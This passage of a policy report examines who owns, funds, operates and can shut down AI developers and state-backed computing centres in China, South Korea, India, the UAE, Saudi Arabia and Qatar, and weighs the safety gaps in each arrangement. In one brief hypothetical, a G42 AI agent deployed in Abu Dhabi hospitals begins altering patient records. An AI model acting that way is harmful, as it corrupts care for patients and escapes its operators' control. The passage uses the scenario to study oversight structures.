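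Registration gives the central state direct power over testing and public release. The measures also require providers to act against illegal use and report illegal content, and regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules. The measures do not apply to models that a company develops and uses only internally, so a developer can train a dangerous system without registering it. It is unclear whether they cover publishing weights on a foreign website, since the developer may not be offering a service to the Chinese public. This is a serious gap in oversight of a company like Zhipu, which had published more than 50 models by mid-2025.

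### Collaboration or control?

Cheng and Lim argue that the Chinese state mostly works with private AI companies and seldom commands them. It holds minority stakes and leaves daily operations to the founders. Local governments use subsidies and selective enforcement to win cooperation, and the companies help shape the rules. When the state is a customer, it restricts how companies may use its data, which undercuts the idea that officials simply trade data for loyalty.

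The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, instead says the Chinese government has wide latitude to intervene in private companies. On this view, a small state shareholding offers little reassurance, because the state has many other ways to influence a company's decisions.

Cheng and Lim's main evidence on ownership is a survey of 15 companies that the science ministry had named AI "national champions". They took the figures from company disclosures and government announcements as of December 2024. State ownership averaged 6.17%, and ten of the companies had none. But the survey covers older companies such as Baidu, Huawei and the camera maker Hikvision, and leaves out Zhipu and DeepSeek. The text also mistakenly gives the number of companies with state shareholders as three. The table shows five, including the computer-vision company Yitu, in which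 the state owns 23.72%.

In one of Cheng and Lim's case studies, a China Mobile subsidiary with a minority stake in the speech-recognition company iFlytek got a seat on the board and a place on a new committee that advises on research priorities. That could affect which models the company trains. In another, the Party secretary of a state shareholder sits on the strategy committee of the insurer Ping An, and the company reported that it had adopted all the committee members' suggestions. Cheng and Lim take this as a sign of influence, but it could equally mean that the members only suggest what management already wants.

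Small state shareholdings are weak evidence of restraint. Cheng and Lim point out that low state ownership helps Chinese companies avoid scrutiny and sanctions abroad, so a government that wanted both firm control and foreign sales would keep its stakes small. They also suggest that companies follow the state's priorities because they have absorbed its expectations. If so, companies would act without needing orders, and the lack of visible orders would be consistent with either restraint or firm control.

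The state has intervened in private companies without relying on a shareholder vote. In November 2020 it halted the share listing of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start. The following July the Cyberspace Administration ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing service Didi, days after its listing in New York. These actions are strong evidence that the state could shut down an AI service quickly, so the commission has the better case on that decision. They are much weaker evidence of control over training and internal testing, where officials would need to know what a developer was doing before they could object. Cheng and Lim's account of negotiation and incentives is more plausible there.

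The most useful evidence would come from open disagreements between developers and officials. If a developer refused an official request to delay a model and kept its subsidies, registration and state customers, that would support Cheng and Lim, while swift punishment would support the commission. Researchers could also compare how developers respond to the same official signal. If companies comply mainly because of incentives, those that depend on subsidies and state customers should comply more readily than those with plenty of their own cash. If they comply mainly because they fear intervention, both groups should comply at about the same rate, whoever owns their shares.

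## Who answers for a computing centre that the state funds and a company runs?

Governments also pay for the machines that developers use to train models, and usually have a company run them. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, groups these schemes by how the public money reaches the machines. It classes China's city-owned data centres as decentralised provision, in which the state supports many separate sites. India's scheme is market-based, because the government lowers the price of time on privately owned machines. South Korea is building one national centre through a joint company in which the state has a minority stake.

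| | China's city-funded centres | South Korea's National AI Computing Center | IndiaAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | City investment vehicles, state banks and state telecoms operators | Private and public shareholders, then lenders | Companies buy the machines; the government pays part of the user's bill |
| Who owns | The city's project company or the telecoms operator | A joint company, 29% public | The companies |
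| Who operates | A contractor or the telecoms operator | The joint company | The companies |
| Who admits users | The operator; the city, for subsidised use | Not settled in August 2026 | IndiaAI, automatically for small requests |
| Who can cut users off | The operator in practice; the authorities by order | The joint company in practice; its agreements are not fully public | The companies in practice; the authorities by order |
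| Who audits | State auditors, for the money | State auditors, if they choose to | The national auditor, for the subsidy |

Suppose a small biotechnology company gets computing time at one of these centres and trains a model that could help a novice make a dangerous virus. The company may have hidden its aim, or it may have honestly described the project as vaccine research without seeing the danger.

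### China: cities build and contractors run

"Intelligent computing centre" is the Chinese term for a data centre full of AI chips. Many cities built one in the early 2020s, much as they had built industrial parks before. Typically, the city's investment vehicle sets up a project company, gives it land and some capital, and borrows the rest from state banks. The project company then buys the equipment, often as a complete system. Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, has sold whole clusters to city investment companies in Kunshan and Nanjing. Finally, the project company hires an operator to find tenants, maintain the machines and collect the rent. Guidance funds matter less here, since they mostly buy shares in companies.

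The three state telecoms operators, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, have a simpler arrangement. They pay for centres out of their own investment budgets and run them with their own staff, so they could not blame a contractor if something went wrong. One example is China Mobile's centre in Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, which opened in 2024 with about 20,000 AI chips.

Commercial tenants usually get access by signing a contract with the operator. Some cities, including Shanghai and Chengdu, also issue vouchers that cover part of a local company's computing bill, and the city decides which companies qualify.

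Many of the centres have stood largely idle. In July 2025 Reuters reported, citing two unnamed sources, that they were using only 20% to 30% of their capacity. In March of that year MIT Technology Review had relayed Chinese press estimates that up to 80% of new capacity was unused. The figures are consistent, but neither is an official count, and both predate the jump in chip prices that DeepSeek faced in 2026. Centres can stand idle during a chip shortage because cities often bought small clusters of older or mixed chips, which are hard to combine for a big training run, whereas DeepSeek wanted large numbers of the newest Nvidia chips.

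A project company with idle machines and loans to repay also has little reason to look closely at a tenant who pays on time.

Since 2025 the central government has tried to restrict new centres and pool existing ones. According to the same Reuters report, the national planning agency began reviewing the whole sector, set conditions for new projects and barred local governments from small ones. In May 2025 the industry ministry published a plan to connect public computing centres under common standards and have a national network largely in place by 2028. The ministry has worked with the three telecoms operators on a platform to sell spare capacity.

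Reuters reported in November 2025, again from unnamed sources, that new data centres with state funding also had to use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign ones. If the report is right, Beijing can impose a condition on centres with many different owners by attaching it to public funding. It could use the same method to make operators report very large training runs, though there is no sign yet that it has.

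Pooling the centres through a national platform could make the biotechnology company easier to notice. If the company splits its work among centres in four cities, each local operator sees only its own share, while the platform's operator could see the total. But the platform's operator would also be one more party between the city and the user. After an accident, the machine owner, the local operator and the platform's operator could each say that checking the user was somebody else's job.

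For now, the local operator would be the first to notice a training run, but it would mostly see a customer using many chips for a long time. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep logs for at least six months and to stop illegal information that their users publish. Training a model does not involve publishing information, and the rules on generative AI do not cover a model that a company uses only internally. To stop the run, the operator would therefore need a right to do so in the customer's contract or an order from the police or a regulator.

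Cities do not generally publish their operating contracts, so it is unclear whether a city can tell its operator to remove a tenant, or whether the operator has to report a suspicious one to the city. State auditors can examine the investment vehicle and the project company, but they mainly check whether officials wasted public money, so they would be more likely to criticise a centre for having no tenants than for having a dangerous one.

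### South Korea: from 51% to 29%

South Korea first planned a national computing centre that the state would control. Public bodies would hold 51% of a joint company and private investors 49%. According to Bizhankook's *The Decisive Reason Why No One Bid*, each side would put in up to 200 billion won over six years, and loans would cover the rest of the cost. The science ministry invited bids in May 2025 and again in June, but received none.

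One deterrent was a buy-back clause, which could require the private partners to buy the public shares. Reports differ on when it applied. Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Sees Zero Bids Twice in a Row* reports that the partners had to buy the shares, with interest, if the joint company was wound up. Bizhankook instead reports that the government could demand a buy-back. Under either version, the private partners would have protected the state against losses at a company they did not control.

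In September 2025, the ministry cut the public share from a majority to below 30%, removed the buy-back clause from the tender and let the private side choose the services and prices, as Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Reopened for Bids with Government Stake Below 30%* reports. It also dropped a requirement that half of the centre's AI chips be Korean by 2030. Two state banks, the Korea Development Bank and the Industrial Bank of Korea, would hold preferred shares, whose holders are usually paid before ordinary shareholders.

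These terms attracted one bid, from a consortium led by Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's IT services company. Asia Business Daily's *Samsung SDS Consortium Finalized as Operator for National AI Computing Center Project* lists its eight other members: Naver Cloud, Samsung C&T, Kakao, Samsung Electronics, Clush, KT, South Jeolla province and a regional property developer. The parties signed their agreements in May 2026 and set the initial capital at 400 billion won, with 116 billion from public sources and 284 billion from the consortium. Most of the public money, 80 billion won, came from the state budget through the Korea Development Bank, according to DigitalToday's *National AI computing centre to get Public Growth Fund investment*. Two public investment funds supplied 18 billion each.

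Samsung SDS has 30% of the joint company, the government 29% and Naver Cloud 26.1%, according to 장 (2026), in *[단독] 국가AI컴퓨팅센터, 닻 올렸다…초대 대표에 삼성SDS 재무통 안정태 선임*. The other members share the remaining 14.9%. The government's 29% may understate the public stake, because the province belongs to the consortium and its money would count as private.

The province's shares could help the government block major decisions. Korean company law, like China's, requires two-thirds of the votes cast for the biggest decisions, so a shareholder with more than a third can always block them. The government's 29% is just short of that, but if the province held a little over 4.3% and voted the same way, they could block such a decision together. This assumes that the public shares carry full voting rights, which preferred shares often do not.

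Staying below 30% also reduces public scrutiny. South Korean law lets the government designate a company as a public institution if the state owns at least half of it, or owns at least 30% and has effective control. Public institutions must publish information about their management. The national audit board must audit companies in which the state holds at least half the capital, but can choose whether to audit those in which it holds less. The first two tenders suggest that the ministry could not have attracted the investors it needed on the old terms, but giving up its majority also meant giving up a good deal of routine accountability.

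*South Korea Joins the Global GPU War* (Han, 2026) reports that the joint company, Korea AI Computing Center (KOACC), will both build and operate the centre. Its first chief executive used to be Samsung SDS's finance chief. KOACC broke ground in Haenam, in the south-west, in August 2026 and aims to have room for 15,000 AI chips by 2028. It will start sooner with machines in a Samsung SDS data centre, according to *해남서 '국가AI컴퓨팅센터' 착공⋯AI고속도로 구축 본격화* (안, 2026), so Samsung SDS, its largest private shareholder, will also be its landlord during that first phase in 2027.

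The shareholder agreement should set out what the state can still decide. DigitalToday reports that the parties are the ministry, its IT promotion agency NIPA and the consortium. Kim (2026), in *The State Is Paying for AI. What Does the Public Own?*, points out that the government has not released the agreement in full. The number of public directors, the decisions that need the state's consent and the capacity reserved for public purposes remain undisclosed. Kim argues that the ministry could publish these without revealing prices or sensitive operating details. That seems right, and the ministry should also disclose whether anyone representing the state can order KOACC to suspend a tenant.

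The state may have more influence as a lender or negotiator than as a shareholder. Its 116 billion won is less than 5% of the centre's expected cost of 2.5 trillion won, most of which will come from loans. State banks may provide some of these loans, which can carry their own conditions. A ministry official told Money Today (2026) that the government and the operators would decide on expansion together.

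If the biotechnology company trained its model at the new centre, KOACC would run the machines and could see how heavily the company was using them. In August 2026 KOACC's early customers were still under discussion, so it is too soon to say what rules the company would have to follow. The clearest legal duty comes from South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026. Developers of the largest models, those trained with at least 10^26 operations, must assess and reduce the models' risks and report the results to the ministry, which can investigate a violation and order the developer to stop it. If KOACC installed 15,000 of the Nvidia B200 chips in its original proposal, a tenant would have to use all of them for about three months to reach that threshold. A specialised biology model could be dangerous with a tiny fraction of that computation.

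### User rules for South Korea's state-bought chips

South Korea has published detailed user rules for a separate scheme. In 2025 the state paid for 13,136 AI chips and placed them with Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao. Kim reports that the three companies kept 2,680 for their own use and that the rest went to public purposes. *「첨단 GPU 활용 지원 사업」 사용자 수시 모집 공모 안내서* (2026), the application guide for small companies, universities and research institutes, explains who does what. NIPA supervises the scheme, and KAIT, an industry association, runs it day to day. An expert panel scores the applications. The cloud companies supply the chips and can take them back.

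Under the guide, a user loses access as soon as someone confirms that it has strayed from the approved purpose. The panel then decides whether to make this permanent. The user can also forfeit its remaining fees and be barred from future rounds. Users must give NIPA information on request and submit a report halfway through the project. Officials check usage every month for the government's own national projects on state-bought chips, according to *국가 인공지능 혁신의 마중물, 국가 인공지능 사업 52개 과제 선정* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Shin & Kim.

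The guide's examples of misuse are running a commercial service, working for third parties, mining cryptocurrency, inflating usage figures with pointless programs and passing chips on to others. It also forbids anything unrelated to the application. If the biotechnology company had hidden its aim and somebody had found out, the cloud company could have stopped it the same day for departing from its application. But a company that trained exactly the model it had described would break none of these rules, however dangerous the model turned out to be.

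Some of the scheme's incentives even favour the dangerous project. The panel scores applicants partly on how openly they will release their results, so a promise to publish a model's weights could help an applicant win chips. Users who keep their chips busy more than 70% of the time can get extra chips that others have left idle. Because officials are watching for waste, they see a long, intensive training run as a success.

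The scheme's small size limits some of the danger. The largest allocation is 256 Nvidia H200 chips until the end of 2026. Even a user who ran them continuously from April would reach only about one-fortieth of the threshold at which the AI Basic Act requires a risk assessment. But this also means that the Act would not require an assessment from anyone on the scheme.

### India: subsidised hours on private machines

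India's government runs its scheme through IndiaAI, a division of the state-owned Digital India Corporation. IndiaAI invited companies to offer computing time at competitive prices and listed those it approved. According to Inc42, IndiaAI and a company can agree to extend a listing beyond its first three years. NeGD (2025), the government's digital services agency, named ten bidders in early 2025, including Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and the data-centre company Yotta.

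In March 2025 the government told the Rajya Sabha (2025), India's upper house, that the companies had offered 14,517 chips at the lowest bid prices, an average of 115 rupees per chip per hour. The government would pay up to 40% of an eligible user's bill. At the average price, 5,000 hours on one chip would cost 575,000 rupees, and the government would pay up to 230,000 of that.

This arrangement avoids some of China's difficulties. If nobody wants the machines, the companies bear most of the loss, and no city has to repay a loan on an empty building. The government can also add or drop suppliers without building anything. Davies and Vipra warn, however, that schemes of this type can end up simply subsidising established companies. The government also has less influence, because it has no seat on a board and no machines of its own to switch off, so its main power is deciding who gets the subsidy.

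IndiaAI uses this power mostly when users apply. A user registers and submits a proposal covering the technical approach, expected impact and estimated resource needs. According to its portal, IndiaAI automatically approves requests for fewer than 5,000 chip-hours, and a committee decides on larger ones. The committee publishes its list of approved users the following month.

A limit of 5,000 hours makes sense for controlling costs but not for controlling danger. It is enough to run eight chips for 26 days. That would not train a leading general model from scratch, but removing the safeguards from a published one takes far less computing time. If the biotechnology company further trained an open-weight biology model on data about viruses, it could probably stay under the limit, and no committee would look at its proposal. A larger request would at least go to people who could ask about misuse.

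Once the work began, the company that owned the machines would see how much computing the user consumed. Directions issued in 2022 by CERT-In, India's national cyber security agency, require data centres and cloud providers to record each customer's identity, ownership and reason for hiring the service, and to keep these records for five years. Both must also report cyber incidents within six hours. The records would help investigators trace the biotechnology company afterwards, but training the model would not in itself be an incident that the provider had to report.

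The right to stop the training run could come from the provider's terms, IndiaAI's policy for users, the provider's agreement with IndiaAI or a government order. The provider is the only one of these parties that can act within minutes. India's Comptroller and Auditor General can examine how the government spent the subsidy, but normally only long after the training has finished.

### What a cut-off right would need

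South Korea's rules for its state-bought chips contain most of what a right to cut off users needs, including a company that can act at once, a panel that reviews the decision and a penalty for the user. Their weakness is that suspension depends on the user's stated purpose. A better rule would allow suspension if a model failed a safety test or the user refused to have it tested. The contract would also have to give an outside tester access to the model. South Korea and India both have public AI safety institutes that could do the testing.

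Operators would have reasons to hesitate before suspending a tenant, because they would lose rent and a tenant that lost weeks of training to a false alarm might sue. If the public funder orders a suspension, the contract could protect an operator that complies and fine one that doesn't. The fine is important because an operator with only a right to suspend would answer to nobody for letting a dangerous training run continue.

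Tenants can also fairly object that officials with access to unfinished models could learn trade secrets or use a safety clause to punish a company they disliked. Limiting tests to large training runs and to independent testers would reduce both risks. But testing only large runs would miss small jobs of the kind that IndiaAI approves automatically, and there is no obvious way to catch those without inspecting a lot of harmless research.

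A developer with enough money could avoid any such clause by renting from an ordinary cloud company. But many users of public schemes come to them because they cannot afford commercial prices, so a government has more bargaining power over them than over most developers. To stop companies from capturing the benefits of public investment, Davies and Vipra recommend that governments explore conditions on access to public computing. A government could attach safety conditions in the same way.

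Kim notes that South Korea's cloud companies also manage the storage that holds checkpoints, the saved copies of a partly trained model. If an operator stopped the chips but left the storage open, the biotechnology company could download its latest checkpoint and continue training elsewhere. The operator would therefore have to freeze both at once, before warning the user.

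## Who makes the decisions in the Gulf's state-backed AI companies?

In Abu Dhabi, the richest of the UAE's seven emirates, a handful of people run the state's AI investments, sit on the boards of the companies that receive them, and set the emirate's AI policy. This is almost the opposite of the problem at Chinese and South Korean computing centres, where the funder, the operator and the body that admits users could each blame another after an accident.

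### The Abu Dhabi group

Four organisations matter most. Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund worth $385 billion, supplies much of the capital. G42 builds data centres, sells AI services and has developed its own language models. MGX buys stakes in AI companies and infrastructure around the world, including Campus IA. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a public research body, develops the Falcon models.

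Khan reports in *UAE's Mubadala takes stake in Abu Dhabi AI firm Group 42* that Mubadala got its minority stake in G42 by handing over two of its own companies, the IT services provider Injazat and Khazna, which builds and rents out data centres. G42 is now Khazna's majority shareholder, and Khazna (2025) announced that MGX and the American investment firm Silver Lake had bought minority stakes. G42 also owns part of MGX, so it has an interest in Khazna both directly and through MGX.

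TII, which holds the weights of the Falcon models, is the simplest of the four to understand because it has no private shareholders. It belongs to the Advanced Technology Research Council, a government body whose secretary-general is Faisal Al Bannai. Officials who wanted to stop the release of a Falcon model would not need to win a shareholder vote or renegotiate a contract.

### Who owns MGX?

MGX has an office in New York and files Form ADV, on which investment advisers tell the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) who owns them. Ithildin's *MGX Fund Management Limited*, a profile on an anonymous website that is hostile to MGX, summarises the form from July 2025. In this second-hand account, two chains of companies meet at MGX Group Holding 1, which owns at least 75% of MGX's management company:

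- The Abu Dhabi government owns at least 75% of Mubadala. Mubadala owns Mamoura Diversified Global Holding, which owns MIC Industrial Investment 2, which owns 50% to 75% of MGX Group Holding 1.
- Group 42 Holding, G42's parent company, owns at least 75% of GX Investments, which also owns 50% to 75% of MGX Group Holding 1.

The profile lists Mubadala and G42 as each owning at least 50%, so MGX appears to be a 50-50 venture between them, assuming the holding company has a single class of shares. But elsewhere the same profile puts Mubadala's holding at 75% or more at every level, which is inconsistent with G42 owning half. A 2024 *Schedule 13D* filed with the SEC provides better evidence for one link in the first ownership chain, listing Mubadala as Mamoura's sole owner.

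Mubadala and G42 each own half of MGX, so neither can outvote the other. But the state's total share, direct and indirect, is more than half because Mubadala also owns part of G42. If Mubadala owned 20% of G42, for example, the state would hold 50% of MGX directly and another 10% through G42. Mubadala's actual stake in G42 is not public. Form ADV normally requires a company to list owners of 25% or more at every level of its ownership chain, but MGX asked the SEC to keep some of this information confidential. The withheld information may well be the names of G42's largest shareholders.

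Public accounts also differ on who ultimately controls Khazna. When Khazna and the Italian energy company Eni notified the European Commission of a joint venture in July 2026, the notice described Khazna as ultimately controlled by Group 42 Holding (G42), according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission was notified of Khazna and Eni's proposed data centre* (2026). The Straits Times says Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser, controls G42. Both could be right if his power comes mainly from his offices and family position rather than from majority ownership.

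Private money has since come in at a lower level of the ownership structure. MGX had raised $49 billion for its first fund by July 2026, with interest from investors in the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe (Nagraj, 2026, *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund*). These investors probably gained little control, because the 12 affiliated general partners listed on MGX's form probably hold the votes, as at DeepSeek.

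### Sheikh Tahnoon's offices

Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a brother of the UAE's president, is the deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi. He chairs the boards of G42, MGX and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, the emirate's oldest sovereign wealth fund, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan*. He also chairs the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, which regulates and develops the emirate's AI policies, investments and research. Besides its regulatory role, the council created one of the industry's main investors. It set up MGX in 2024, according to Middle East AI News' *MGX closes near-$50 billion raise for AI bets*.

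In October 2025 the president changed the council's membership. EnterpriseAM reported that the new members included Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, and Al Bannai, who oversees TII. The table shows how the council overlaps with the two boards. The MGX column may be incomplete because it lists only the directors Ithildin names.

| Person | AI council | G42 board | MGX board | Other position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
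| Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed | Chair | Chair | Chair | National security adviser |
| Khaldoon Al Mubarak | Secretary-general | Director | Vice-chair | Chief executive of Mubadala |
| Jassem Al Zaabi | Member | Director | Director | Chairman of Abu Dhabi's finance department |
| Peng Xiao | Member | Director | Director | Chief executive of G42 |
| Faisal Al Bannai | Member | – | – | Head of TII's parent body |
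| Martin Edelman | – | Director | Director | General counsel of G42 |
| Brad Smith | – | Director | – | President of Microsoft |
| Egon Durban | – | Director | – | Co-chief executive of Silver Lake |

Four of G42's seven directors sit on the AI council. They can win any ordinary board vote without the other three.

An owner, a customer and a regulator usually want different things, and safety problems often come to light because one of them complains about another. Suppose G42 sold Abu Dhabi's hospitals an AI agent that began to alter patient records. The hospitals would want compensation, a regulator might want to suspend the agent everywhere, and G42 would want to keep selling it. Such a product is realistic for G42, whose board planned at its last meeting of 2025 to deploy agents in healthcare and government services and to expand its safety frameworks, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's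 *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting*.

In Abu Dhabi, Tahnoon would chair both the seller and the council responsible for AI policy. Al Zaabi would sit on the seller's board and the council, and would head the department that manages the government's money. They could have the agent switched off within the hour. They would also have a reason to keep the problem quiet, especially if G42 were trying to raise money. In July 2026 G42 was considering selling shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), which relayed a Wall Street Journal report.

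The hospitals' regulator, Abu Dhabi's health department, could still investigate. Authority within the ruling family isn't completely concentrated either. Sheikh Mansour, another of the president's brothers, became Mubadala's chairman in 2023, and the crown prince is the AI council's vice-chair. If the two men disagreed with Tahnoon about a dangerous system, they could take the matter to the president, though the public would probably not hear about it.

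### What can G42's private shareholders block?

Silver Lake and Microsoft are G42's best-known private shareholders. When Silver Lake invested, its co-CEO, Egon Durban, joined G42's board. Microsoft paid $1.5 billion for a minority stake and a board seat, which went to its president, Brad Smith (Microsoft, 2024). Neither company's percentage stake is public.

Smith has one vote out of seven, and he would lose even if Durban and Edelman voted with him. Edelman is G42's general counsel, so he is not an outsider in the way the other two are. Microsoft and Silver Lake may have negotiated vetoes over decisions such as selling a subsidiary or taking on a large debt, but none is publicly known, and such vetoes would not cover the release of a model.

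Company law also protects shareholders with large minority stakes. G42's parent appears to have registered in Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial free zone whose company law closely follows England's. Changing a company's articles there requires 75% of the votes cast, so shareholders with more than a quarter of the votes could block a change. Microsoft and Silver Lake may not have that much between them.

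A board seat is more useful for finding things out. Smith can read the board's papers, ask Xiao how G42 tested a system and have his objections recorded in the minutes. But as a director he owes the company a duty of confidentiality, so he cannot simply pass what he learns to the US government or the press. If G42 ignored his objections, he could resign. Because he is Microsoft's president, his resignation would alarm other American suppliers, but he could probably use that threat only once.

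Microsoft has more power as a supplier than as a shareholder. G42 sells services that run on Microsoft's cloud, and the two companies signed an assurance agreement, developed with the US and UAE governments, that restricts how G42 can use American technology. If Microsoft withdrew its cloud services, G42 would have to replace them or let down its customers, however its board voted.

### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

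Saudi Arabia has put most of its AI effort into one company, Humain. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched it in May 2025 with himself as chairman. He is also prime minister and chairman of the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the sovereign wealth fund that set Humain up. He also chairs the board of the Saudi Data and AI Authority, which regulates the sector and originally developed Allam, the Arabic language model that Humain now offers. These positions give him formal authority over Humain, its owner and its regulator. His position is stronger than Tahnoon's because he heads the government, while Tahnoon answers to a president who can dismiss him.

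On 1 November 2026 Aramco, the state oil company, completed its purchase of 49% of Humain, and PIF kept 51%. *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026) reports that Aramco is to contribute about $2.6 billion in cash during the year, along with AI and computing assets. The value of those assets is undisclosed, so Humain's valuation can't be calculated from the cash and the 49% stake alone.

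The two holdings add up to 100%, so Humain's parent company has no direct foreign shareholders. It has some indirect private shareholders through Aramco, whose shares trade in Riyadh. Investors other than the government and PIF own roughly 2.5% of Aramco, which gives them an indirect stake of about 1.2% in Humain.

Under Saudi company law, Aramco's 49% stake is large enough to block changes to Humain's articles. Aramco and Humain's other shareholder, PIF, will also oversee the company's growth plans together, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *أرامكو" تكمل الاستحواذ على 49% من "هيوماين" بضخ 9.9 مليار ريال* (2026). Aramco could in principle restrain PIF, but the state controls both, and PIF's governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, has chaired Aramco since 2019. Aramco also has good reason to ask whether Humain's services are safe, because it plans to depend on them in its own oil and gas operations.

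Humain's foreign partners and suppliers include the chip makers Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, the cloud providers Amazon and Microsoft, and the AI developer xAI, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026). Some may own part of a particular project, as AMD and Cisco agreed to do in a data-centre venture with Humain in November 2025. That gives them a say over the project but not over Humain's language model, Allam.

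Humain develops models, runs data centres and offers a chatbot to the public. It can therefore make every safety decision about its own models, from training to shutdown, and its chief executive, Tareq Amin, probably makes most of them. Humain can withhold computing power from a partner's model, such as xAI's Grok, but the partner keeps the weights. Humain will become a more important operator if it reaches its target of 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030.

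By September 2026 Humain was preparing for a possible share listing but had not announced a date or size. A prospectus would probably reveal more about its board, contracts and dealings with other state bodies than all its announcements so far, as Zhipu's prospectus did for that company. But selling a small block of shares would not change the crown prince's authority.

Qatar started later. Its state AI company, Qai, belongs to the country's sovereign wealth fund and has agreed to a $20 billion infrastructure partnership with Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm (Blake, 2026, *Saudi Aramco Buys $2.6B Stake in HUMAIN*). Who could shut down a model there will depend on which partner appoints the operator and what the operator's contracts allow.

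### Fast orders, few explanations

Concentrated authority has a safety advantage. If people began using a model to help them attack power grids, a person who chairs the developer, owns the data centres through another company and directs national security could stop it almost at once, without having to establish whether the operator had a contractual right to suspend its tenant. Foreign governments would also know whom to contact.

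The objection is that such a person doesn't have to justify giving an order or failing to give one, and can override a safety team as quickly as they can make any other decision. An engineer at G42 who thought Xiao was ignoring a dangerous result could complain to the AI council, where Xiao is a member, or to the council's chairman, who also chairs G42. The UAE's parliament is advisory, and citizens elect only half its members.

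G42's break with its Chinese suppliers is the best-documented test of both views. The company had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology firms, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The New York Times later reported that in June 2023 the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, raised American concerns about G42 with Tahnoon at the White House. In December Xiao told the Financial Times that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. By February 2024 he said that the company had sold its Chinese investments, and Microsoft invested in G42 that April.

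The change took less than a year, which is fast for a company replacing equipment and selling shares. Sullivan could also speak directly to G42's chairman, which helped. But G42 needed American chips, and a company with an ordinary board would have had the same reason to give in. The episode is therefore stronger evidence that G42 can carry out an unwelcome order than that it did so because authority was concentrated.

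The decision can also be only partly traced to one person. Xiao announced it and gave the reasons. Tahnoon's role is known mainly because American officials talked to reporters. Otherwise, an outsider might have taken the decision for an ordinary commercial choice by the chief executive. Tahnoon could have acted as G42's chairman, as head of the AI council or as national security adviser. Someone who wanted to challenge the order would need to know which, because a shareholder can dispute a chairman's decision in court but has much less chance against a national security order.

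Outsiders also had trouble checking what G42 had done. According to press reports in 2024, Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm that Tahnoon oversees, took over managing the G42 fund that had held the Chinese shares. If so, some of the separation may have been a transfer of responsibilities within the same network. A safety order could fail in a similar way if G42 gave a copy of a model's weights to a sister company and then truthfully reported that it had stopped running the model.

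The US government, which could deny G42 chips, did demand an explanation from the company. In January 2024 the chairman of a congressional committee also asked the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on G42. This made G42 accountable, but Washington was asking about China and might not have shown the same interest in how G42 tested its models. Washington also has less leverage over the company since the Trump administration significantly relaxed export controls on the UAE. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) criticises that change because it is unclear what the United States got in return.

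Foreign officials without that kind of leverage achieve less by asking questions. In May 2025 US senators Elizabeth Warren and Jeff Merkley wrote to MGX asking it to preserve documents about its $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Their party was in the minority, so they could not issue a subpoena on their own, and MGX had little to lose by ignoring them.

In 2023 TII published the weights of Falcon 40B, then one of the strongest open models, under a licence that required some commercial users to pay royalties. About a week later it dropped the royalties and almost all other restrictions. Few public institutions could change their terms so quickly. No outside body had to approve either step, even though releasing the weights was irreversible. Falcon 40B was too weak for this to matter much, but deciding as quickly would be dangerous with a model that could help someone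 make a biological weapon.

State control does not always make decisions fast. The state controls both PIF and Aramco, but they took more than a year to complete Humain's sale to Aramco after signing non-binding terms in October 2025. This suggests that decisions slow down when they have to pass through a listed company, which must publish accounts and consider outside shareholders. The sale is weak evidence about emergencies, though, because valuing assets takes longer than switching off a server.

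Abu Dhabi could add some accountability without slowing these decisions down. Tahnoon or Xiao could still shut down a system immediately, but would have to give their reasons within a few days to a separate office with no members from G42, MGX or the AI council. That office could question their reasons, and could also hear complaints from engineers when nobody had ordered a shutdown. The emirate has already created something comparable for investors. The free zone where MGX has its headquarters has its own courts, which apply English common law and employ senior judges from abroad. Abu Dhabi set up those courts because foreign companies wanted an independent body to settle their disputes, and G42's American customers and shareholders could press for a safety office on the same grounds.

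## How much control do American suppliers and regulators keep over AI systems in the Gulf?

American companies hold only minority stakes in G42 and no direct stake in Humain, but both companies depend on American chips, and G42 runs much of its business on Microsoft's cloud. American suppliers can restrict what G42 and Humain do by writing conditions into contracts, and the US Commerce Department can do so by deciding who may receive chips and on what terms.

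### The agreement between Microsoft and G42

Despite its name, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement is between two companies, Microsoft and G42. They drafted it in close consultation with the US and UAE governments and announced it in April 2024, along with Microsoft's investment in G42. Microsoft called the agreement binding in its announcement. The companies committed to following American and international rules on trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity, and to tightening security at their shared infrastructure.

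Neither Microsoft nor G42 appears to have published the text of their agreement. Much of what outsiders know about its enforcement comes from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who told Reuters in May 2024 that Microsoft could seek financial penalties from G42 through arbitration in London. Microsoft would then not have to rely on the UAE's courts. Smith also said the companies had yet to work out how to protect model weights. One idea was to keep the weights and the chips in a separate, locked part of the data centre.

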